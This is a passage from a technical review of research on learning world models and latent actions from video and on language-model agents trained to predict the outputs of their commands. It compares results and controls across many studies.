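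They first swapped in other frozen encoders and kept the rest of the policy the same. On LIBERO's simulated tasks, success was 97.3% with V-JEPA 2.1 and 94.9% with DINOv2. The gap was larger on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, wording and layout of those tasks, with 79.3% success for V-JEPA 2.1 and 67.0% for DINOv2. In this controlled comparison, which the V-JEPA 2 trials lacked, features learned from video did better than features learned from still images.

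Zhang and colleagues then pretrained the predictor on DROID with the actions left out, and trained the whole policy on each benchmark's usual demonstrations. Success in per cent:

| Test | Predictor from scratch | Pretrained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 97.3 | 98.7 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 79.3 | 91.5 |
| Simulated humanoid | 50.9 | 55.6 |
| Two tasks on a real two-armed robot | 45 | 80 |

Training the unpretrained policy almost three times as long on the LIBERO demonstrations raised its LIBERO-Plus score only to 81.6%.

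The predictor was pretrained without actions, but it received a written instruction and the arm's current position along with the video. On LIBERO-Plus, pretraining helped most on tasks with reworded instructions, where success rose from 64.9% to 94.6%, so the predictor probably learned something about how instructions relate to events. DROID also shows robots at work, which is much closer to the final tasks than internet video is. It includes the arm's movements too, but the experiments don't test a predictor pretrained on the same clips with those movements, which would be the natural comparison. PRTS, a larger policy pretrained with actions, did worse on LIBERO-Plus (84.5%) but better on the real robot, where it succeeded in 39 of 40 trials, compared with 32 for V-JEPA Policy.

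### Physics learned by watching

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) studies what V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, learned about how objects behave. Garrido and colleagues used the infant test that Maes and colleagues later applied to LeWorldModel. The model processes two videos that match except that one contains an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out.

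V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, and in 66% and 62% of pairs on two others. Guessing would give 50%. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did barely better than networks with random weights. A V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of tutorial videos still scored above 70% on every property the researchers tested with IntPhys.

V-JEPA did best on properties of single objects, such as continuing to exist when out of sight. It was not significantly better than an untrained network on collisions or on whether solid objects block each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such events may be rare in the training videos, that the model may process too few frames per second, or that a learner may have to handle objects to learn how they interact.

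Later tests found much less evidence of physical understanding. *IntPhys 2* (2025) uses more complex scenes, and most video models scored at chance on it while people were almost perfect. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested the surprise measure itself on V-JEPA 2. It used rendered videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap, and in each setting the ball stopped in one video and kept falling in the other. Stopping is possible only on the platform, and falling further only through the gap. In both settings the model's error was higher on average when the ball stopped, so its surprise depended on how the ball moved, not on whether the motion was possible.

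The features may still contain some physical information that the prediction error doesn't measure. Hristov and colleagues trained a linear classifier on V-JEPA 2's features to separate possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2. It was right 57.9% of the time, compared with 49.2% for features from a pixel-predicting model. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports 55% to 68% accuracy for probes on several video models. Apart from the 49.2%, these results are above chance but modest for models trained on so much video.

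### The person holding the camera

A defender of learning through action can reply that internet video isn't passive. People film while they walk, cook and turn to look at things, and when their hand pushes a cup, the cup slides. A network trained on such video learns from the effects of actions, even though nobody recorded the actions.

The reply is right about what the video contains. V-JEPA 2 therefore shows only that an encoder's training loss doesn't need a record of actions, not that the encoder can learn without their effects. But the reply also implies that a learner may not need the commands. How much it loses without them depends on how well they can be inferred from the picture. A camera's movement is often easy to infer, and in *Learning to See by Moving* a network inferred it for a car. But the picture doesn't show how hard a hand presses against a wall, or which of two randomly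 jumping dots the viewer controls.

The evidence so far doesn't support the idea that first-person video teaches more than video filmed by a bystander, as we would expect if the effects of the camera carrier's actions were especially instructive. V-JEPA scored almost at chance on IntPhys when Garrido and colleagues trained it only on Something-Something, a set of clips that Assran and colleagues classify as first-person. Training on 128 hours of tutorials, which Assran and colleagues classify as filmed from outside, worked well, even though Something-Something is larger, at about 168 hours. The two sets also differ in ways other than viewpoint, since the Something-Something clips last only a few seconds and concentrate on a narrow range of movements.

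In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, compared with 54% for a V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorials and 52% for V-JEPA 2. These scores are all too close to chance to separate the models. Su and colleagues suggest adding recordings of the child's movement, for example from an accelerometer on the camera. That experiment would bear directly on whether the commands matter, because the movement signal could change while the video stayed the same.

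### Inferring the missing actions

A network can also infer a stand-in for each missing action. Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, introduced a method called LAPO that does this with two networks. The inverse network $I$ receives two successive frames and outputs a code $z_t$, called a latent action. The forward network $F$ receives the earlier frame and the code, and predicts the later frame:

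$$z_t = I(o_t, o_{t+1}), \qquad \hat o_{t+1} = F(o_t, z_t)$$

Both train on the same loss, $\lVert \hat o_{t+1} - o_{t+1} \rVert^2$. Because there is no recorded action to use as a target, the code only has to help the forward network predict $o_{t+1}$.

Without a further restriction, the inverse network could copy the whole later frame into the code. LAPO therefore replaces each code with the nearest entry from a short learned list, so the code has room only for what changed between the frames. In a game where a paddle can move left, move right or stay still, three entries are enough if nothing else in the picture moves unpredictably. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) proves that a version of this method with an added entropy term recovers suitable codes under certain conditions.

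The codes aren't matched to real commands. Entry 2 might mean "left", but the video doesn't show which button moves the paddle left. LAPO therefore uses the inverse network to label every transition in the video with a code, trains a policy to predict the code from the current frame, and then trains a small decoder to turn codes into real commands, using examples where the commands were recorded.

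Schmidt and Jiang tried this on the 16 Procgen games, using videos of expert play. About 200 labelled transitions were enough for their agent to beat an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent that had trained for four million steps. The labels were needed only to translate the codes into actions, because the experts' skill was already in the videos.

Genie (2024) uses the same idea to build a simulator. According to the summary in *VideoWorld* (2025), it infers latent actions from video and predicts the next frame from them and the earlier frames. A person can then choose a latent action at each step to control the generated video like a game.

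### When the background moves too

LAPO's codes record whatever the forward network can't predict from the earlier frame. In a simple game, this information is mostly the player's action, but in a street video it can be the movement of a passing bus.

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, tested this on simulated bodies, such as a running cheetah, in front of natural videos, with a shaking camera and changing colours. LAPO's codes predicted the true actions poorly. Their improved version, LAOM, predicts features instead of pixels and infers each code from frames up to ten steps apart. Its codes were eight times more accurate, as measured by a linear probe, but the resulting policies still did little better than policies that only imitated the few labelled recordings.

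The timing of the labels made the larger difference. When Nikulin and colleagues used action labels for 2.5% of the data while learning the codes, instead of only afterwards to train the decoder, performance rose by an average factor of 4.2. The policies scored 0.44, where 1 is the score of imitation with every action labelled.

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, explain the failure by splitting the change between two frames into a part $q$ caused by the action and a part $\varepsilon$ caused by everything else:

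$$o_{t+1} = o_t + q + \varepsilon$$

The forward network receives $o_t$ but gets information about $\varepsilon$ only through the code, so a code that records part of $\varepsilon$ lowers the loss. For linear networks, Lee and colleagues prove that every code that minimizes the loss depends on the new background. Suppose the forward network has to predict the positions of the two dots and the code can hold only two numbers. If the random dot typically jumps twice as far as the controlled one, recording the random dot's jumps removes four times as much squared error, so the code records those instead of the controlled dot's movements.

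They also found the effect in LAPA, a robot system with latent actions. They took a pair of frames and replaced the robot in the later frame with a different robot making the same movement, which should have left the code unchanged. But when the forward network received the original first frame and the new code, it drew the replacement robot, so the code had copied the robot's appearance from the later frame.

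Lee and colleagues add that codes learned from first-person video tend to record the camera's motion. This motion reflects a real action by whoever carries the camera, but it is of little use to a robot arm whose camera is fixed. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) lists several signals that can tie the codes to the right movement: a small labelled set, views of the same event from several cameras, and paired recordings that show which changes belong to the agent. Outlining the agent can also help but is not always enough. In *Segment to Focus* (2026), the outline of a simulated cheetah includes so much background motion at its edges that the code still has to record it.

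Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, use none of these signals. Their method, Agent-State LAM, reduces each frame to a short list of numbers and trains that list to identify its own frame among nearby ones. Wallpaper and the robot's colour look alike in all the nearby frames, so they don't help, whereas the robot's pose does. To test the codes, they froze either the background or the agent and measured how much of the code's response came from the background. They also trained policies with a decoder that had 32 labelled recordings. The last column is the mean of their normalised scores on four tasks, where higher is better:

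| Method | Action labels while learning the codes | Background's share | Policy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | none | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| LAOM | none | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| LAOM | 32,000 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| LAOM | 128,000 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Agent-State LAM | none | 0.09 | 0.37 |

Agent-State LAM did almost as well as LAOM did with 128,000 labels, which weakens the claim by Nikulin and colleagues that supervision is required. But LAOM with the most labels scored slightly higher even though its codes responded more to the background, so the labels must do more than remove the background. Agent-State LAM also assumes that the agent is what changes most distinctively from frame to frame. If a second person is waving in the video, its training could favour that person's pose.

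Not every study finds the problem. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) reports transferring a person's movement from one video to another without transferring any of the background. This result comes from looking at example videos, which is weaker evidence than the experiments that swapped the robot or froze the background.

### One code for several robots

A command such as "turn joint 3 by five degrees" means something different on every robot, but the resulting movement can be the same. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SCAR*, look for codes that describe the movement regardless of the robot. SCAR uses an inverse and a forward network like LAPO's, and initializes the forward network from a pretrained video generator. A penalty keeps the codes close to random noise, which limits the visual detail they can carry. SCAR also trains a classifier to identify the robot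 from the code, and trains the inverse network to make that classifier fail.

The inverse network needs the later frame, which doesn't exist yet when the robot chooses an action, so another network learns to compute the code from the robot's command and the current view. This network has to be trained on recorded commands. The main robot experiment uses 300 recordings from each of three simulated robots and only ten from a fourth. Liu and colleagues report that a world model driven by the codes adapted better to scarce data than one driven by the raw commands.

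Their theorem guarantees only that the method recovers the common movement up to a separate relabelling for each robot, so the robots may not share a code. If left and right were equally common for every robot, one robot's codes for them could be swapped. The classifier couldn't detect the swap, and the forward network could still predict correctly because the frame shows which robot it is. The trained codes seem to match across robots more closely than the theorem guarantees, since codes inferred from one robot's video produced the corresponding movement in a picture of another.

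*Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (Sridhar, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler common signal, the path the gripper traces across the image. A detector can extract this path from video without recorded commands. Learning to predict it generally helped policies transfer to new robots more than learning to predict object outlines or verbal descriptions of the movement. Signals of this kind also let policies benefit from robot data without actions.

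### How much action data is still needed

Every system here that controls a robot or plays a game used recorded actions or practice at some stage, so passive video has not replaced action data. The amount needed depends on what the system must learn from the actions. LAPO used them only to match codes to buttons, and 200 transitions were enough. V-JEPA 2 had to learn how an arm moves and what its movements look like, which took up to 62 hours of recordings. According to *LAFP* (2026), earlier studies of codes learned from video show that labels for about 10% of the data significantly improve later imitation.

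These figures show how much action data was enough, but not how much more would have been needed without the video. Measuring that means training with and without the video on the same action data, at several sizes. Nikulin and colleagues came closest, with between 2 and 128 labelled recordings. When LAOM used the labels while learning its codes, it beat policies trained on those recordings alone. V-JEPA Policy also did better with the same demonstrations when its predictor had been pretrained, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test how many fewer demonstrations it then needed.

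Video and action data also seem to teach partly different things, and Zhu describes them as complementary. Video supplied features that held up when the lighting, layout or wording changed, which 62 hours of data from one type of arm could hardly provide. V-JEPA may fail with collisions and solid objects because some things can only be learned by acting, but rare examples or a low frame rate would also explain the failures. Video most clearly lacks the link between a particular robot's commands and what its camera records. A new body or camera position can change that link, and the robot then needs some recorded actions or practice to relearn it.

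## Language-model agents that predict the results of their actions

Forward prediction requires only a record of actions and what followed them, and both can be text. A language-model agent may run a terminal command, edit a program or click a link, and then receive an output, an error message or a new page. Chu and colleagues treat software and websites as a domain with its own laws, such as the rules that determine what a program does.

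### A command and its output

Suppose a folder contains two files, and an agent deletes one and lists what is left. This gives one training example:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| State | Earlier commands and outputs, which show that the folder contains `draft.txt` and `notes.txt` |
| Command | `rm draft.txt && ls` |
| Output (the prediction target) | `notes.txt` |

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens and gives a probability to every possible next token. If $O$ is the set of positions that the output occupies, and $y_{<i}$ is all the text before position $i$, including the command, the loss is

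$$-\sum_{i \in O} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

A model that ignored the deletion might give "draft" a probability of 0.8 as the first token and "notes" 0.2, for a loss of 1.61. If training raises the probability of "notes" to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05. The target is fixed, as in pixel prediction, so collapse is not a danger.

Agents usually train on records of commands and their outputs, but the loss covers only the commands, and the outputs serve as context for choosing the next one. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *ECHO* that adding the outputs to the loss takes almost no extra computation, because the model already processes them. The same network then represents the state, predicts the output and chooses the next command, so researchers usually measure the benefit by counting completed tasks.

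These models have already trained on trillions of tokens, mostly text and code written by people. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a text game about household tasks, a model with 7 billion weights correctly predicted the result of an action 46% of the time before any training on the game. The experiments below therefore measure what predicting outcomes adds to that knowledge, not what an agent could learn from scratch.

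### Code World Model

*CWM* (2025) presents Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model from Meta. After ordinary pretraining, Meta trained it on two kinds of records of actions and their effects.

In the first kind, the action is a line of Python and the observation is the local variables after the line runs. For example, `y += y * i` adds $y \times i$ to $y$, so if $y$ and $i$ are both 2, the model has to predict that $y$ becomes 6. Meta collected such traces from more than 120 million functions, leaving out global variables and any effects outside the program.

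The second kind of training data came from other language models working as software engineers. Meta gave them projects with bugs, some real and some introduced by Meta, and let them run commands and edit files. The three million records include failed attempts, since these also show how the environment responds. Code World Model learned to predict both the agents' actions and the environment's responses, though Meta left a random half of the responses out of the loss because they were repetitive.

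The finished model fixed 53.9% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. It had also gone through extensive reinforcement learning, so this score doesn't isolate the value of prediction. A smaller experiment does so better. Meta trained models with 8 billion weights on the same total amount of text and changed only the data in the last seventh of training. The first row is a model without any of the three special datasets, and each later row adds one. Scores are in per cent:

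| Data added | Predicting a program's output | Fixing bugs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 14.6 |
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6 | 18.6 |
| Python traces | 73.9 | 18.4 |
| Agents' records | 74.5 | 22.1 |

The traces greatly improved the skill they train but had no effect on fixing bugs. The agents' records improved bug fixing by 3.7 points, or about 18 problems out of 500. Those records also contain the agents' commands, so the model may have improved by imitating the commands rather than by predicting the responses.

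### Trying what the expert did not do

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected data on the results of agents' own actions. At each step of an expert demonstration, the model proposed several alternatives to the expert's action, and the researchers executed each one and recorded the result. On a shopping site, for example, the result might be an error message after the agent enters an invalid date.

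In one method, implicit world modelling, the model first learns to predict the result of each action, including the expert's, and then learns to imitate the expert. In a second method, self-reflection, the model compares the result of its own action with the result of the expert's and writes an explanation of why the expert's was better. It then trains on the explanation together with the expert's action. Both methods use the expert's choices but not rewards.

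The table gives success rates in per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion weights, except for the search task, where the score measures overlap with the correct answer:

| Environment | Imitation only | Implicit world modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Travel planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
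| Using software tools (BFCLv3) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Customer-service tools (Tau-Bench) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Answering questions by search (SearchQA) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Websites (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods also beat imitation in every environment with the two other models the researchers tested, using the same number of training steps. On WebShop, an eighth of the demonstrations was enough to beat imitation trained on all of them. The advantage persisted when the researchers then trained the agents with rewards.

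Two baselines help explain the gains. One had the model write reasons for the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, and it did worse than plain imitation (25.0% on WebShop). The other trained the model to prefer the expert's action to its own alternatives, also without seeing the results, and reached 53.1%. Seeing the results therefore seems to have helped, although the second baseline's training was unstable and the researchers reported its best checkpoint. They did not test whether incorrect results would have helped as much.

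### Predicting outputs while learning from rewards

Shrivastava and colleagues added the prediction loss to reinforcement learning in a terminal. Their baseline was GRPO, which samples several attempts at a task and makes the more successful ones more likely. In one of their settings, fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded, so GRPO alone learns little from most of them. With the prediction loss, the model can also learn from failed attempts, because they still contain outputs to predict.

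On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult tasks, the added loss raised the success rate of a model with 8 billion weights from 2.7% to 5.2%, and of one with 14 billion from 5.2% to 10.8%. Both rates roughly doubled, but the absolute gains are small. The smaller model went from 12 successes to 23 in 445 attempts. A model already trained to imitate expert demonstrations improved only from 7.6% to 7.9%.

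Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, also tried the method on models already trained to imitate expert records. The success rate rose from 5.6% to 5.9% for a model with 4 billion parameters and fell from 12.3% to 9.6% for one with 8 billion, though the larger model solved slightly more tasks with the method when it had 16 attempts at each. The method therefore seems to help most when the model has little experience of terminals.

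Too much weight on prediction caused a failure that resembles collapse. Shrivastava and colleagues found that when they used four times their chosen weight, training could end with an agent whose commands produced predictable but useless outputs. The model can't change the output of a given command, but it can choose commands whose outputs are easy to predict.

Literal prediction also treats every token of an output alike, much as pixel prediction treated the background of an Atari game like the bullets. Several methods from 2026 therefore choose what to predict:

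- *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) uses only the steps at which the agent was unsure what to do.
- *Model What Matters* (2026) selects the outputs to predict by looking at the agent's later responses.
- *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) trains the agent on what it needs to know before acting, which the next output may not contain.
- *Antares* (2026), which describes models that look for security flaws in code, trains for similar representations of outputs that play similar roles.

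*EnvRL* (2026) keeps forward prediction and adds inverse prediction.

### Three possible sources of gain

If an agent improves after training on command outputs, its representations may now encode what commands do. The improvement could also come from seeing more domain text, which makes the model familiar with the wording and layout of outputs regardless of which command produced them. Or training may have improved the model's choice of actions without teaching it anything about their effects, for instance by making it less likely to repeat a command that failed.

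Comparing an agent before and after training can't separate these explanations, but some experiments can:

| Experiment | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Pair each command with a real output from a different step | Whether the relation between command and output matters, since the domain text stays |
| Substitute unrelated logs for the outputs | Whether text from the same domain matters |
| Train longer on the commands alone | Whether more practice at choosing actions is enough |
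| Give rewards at random | Whether the training procedure helps without any information about the environment |
| Probe the representations for the environment's state | Whether the features have improved |

To remove the influence of rewards and imitation, Shrivastava and colleagues continued training one of their agents on the prediction loss alone. Success rose by 3.8 points on tasks like those it had trained on, and by 10.0 and 5.2 points on two less familiar sets, but fell by 3.9 points on a third. For the less familiar sets, they kept only attempts in which every command was valid. The gains can't come from copying successful commands, but they could come from better features or more domain text. They are also somewhat optimistic because they are the best results from each training run.

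### Wrong outputs and random rewards

Che and colleagues ran the most direct test. Their model read a state and an action and wrote a prediction of the next observation, and the reward was the similarity between the prediction and the real observation. In one control, the reward came from comparing the prediction with a real observation from a different step. In another, a coin flip decided the reward. The table shows results in per cent for the household game, where the agent either received a list of permitted actions or had to compose its own:

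| Training | Correct predictions | Success with a list | Success without a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| Correct observations | 57.0 | 37.3 | 9.0 |
| Observations from other steps | 27.3 | 34.6 | 14.5 |
| Coin flips | 52.8 | 30.4 | 14.3 |

With a list, training on wrong observations produced 89% of the gain from training on correct ones, and training on coin flips produced 73%. Without a list, the model trained on correct observations did worse than both controls. With a list, it did 2.7 points better than the model trained on wrong observations, which is hardly more than the spread of about two points that an earlier study found across three runs of the same method.

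Better choice of actions explains most of this result. On steps with a list, the untrained model failed to carry out any action 63% of the time, often because the command was malformed or impossible. After training, the failure rate was 14% to 20%. The untrained model also spent a quarter of its steps repeating itself, which all three kinds of training reduced to about 3% or less. The trained models considered more alternatives before acting, even when training had made their predictions worse. Coin flips also slightly improved an agent that browses websites from screenshots.

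These experiments used models with 7 billion weights that initially did very poorly on the tasks. A model that already issues valid commands has less to gain from the training procedure alone, so correct observations might account for more of its improvement. Che and colleagues also describe a Rubik's cube study by Gupta and others (2025) that supports the idea that learning to predict improves a model's features. Training a model to predict the true state of the cube made that state easier to recover with a probe, and higher probe accuracy predicted larger gains from later reinforcement learning.

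*Don't Mask the Environment* tested other controls. Its method, ActObs, trains on both the commands and the outputs in expert records. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded on Terminal-Bench 2.0, for a model with 8 billion weights before any reinforcement learning:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Commands only | 9.2 |
| Commands only, for twice as long | 9.3 |
| Commands and correct outputs (ActObs) | 7.9 |
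| Commands and unrelated logs | 7.9 |
| Commands and outputs from other records | 3.7 |
| Outputs only | 0.0 |

Wrong outputs did much more harm here than in the study by Che and colleagues, perhaps because the model trained directly on the wrong text. Correct outputs did no better than unrelated logs and worse than no outputs, so the harm from wrong outputs doesn't show that correct ones helped.

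The benefit of ActObs appeared only after reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-weight ActObs model then solved 27.0% of the tasks at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 23.6% for the model trained only on commands, although it succeeded less often in a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%). Its commands varied more in details such as file paths and options, which makes it more likely that one of several attempts works. Making the commands-only model's choices more random did not close the gap.

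Training on outputs first and then on commands, the order used in implicit world modelling, gave 23.6%, the same as training on commands alone. The controls with unrelated logs and with outputs from other records stopped before reinforcement learning. Continuing them through reinforcement learning would show whether the later gain depends on correct outputs.
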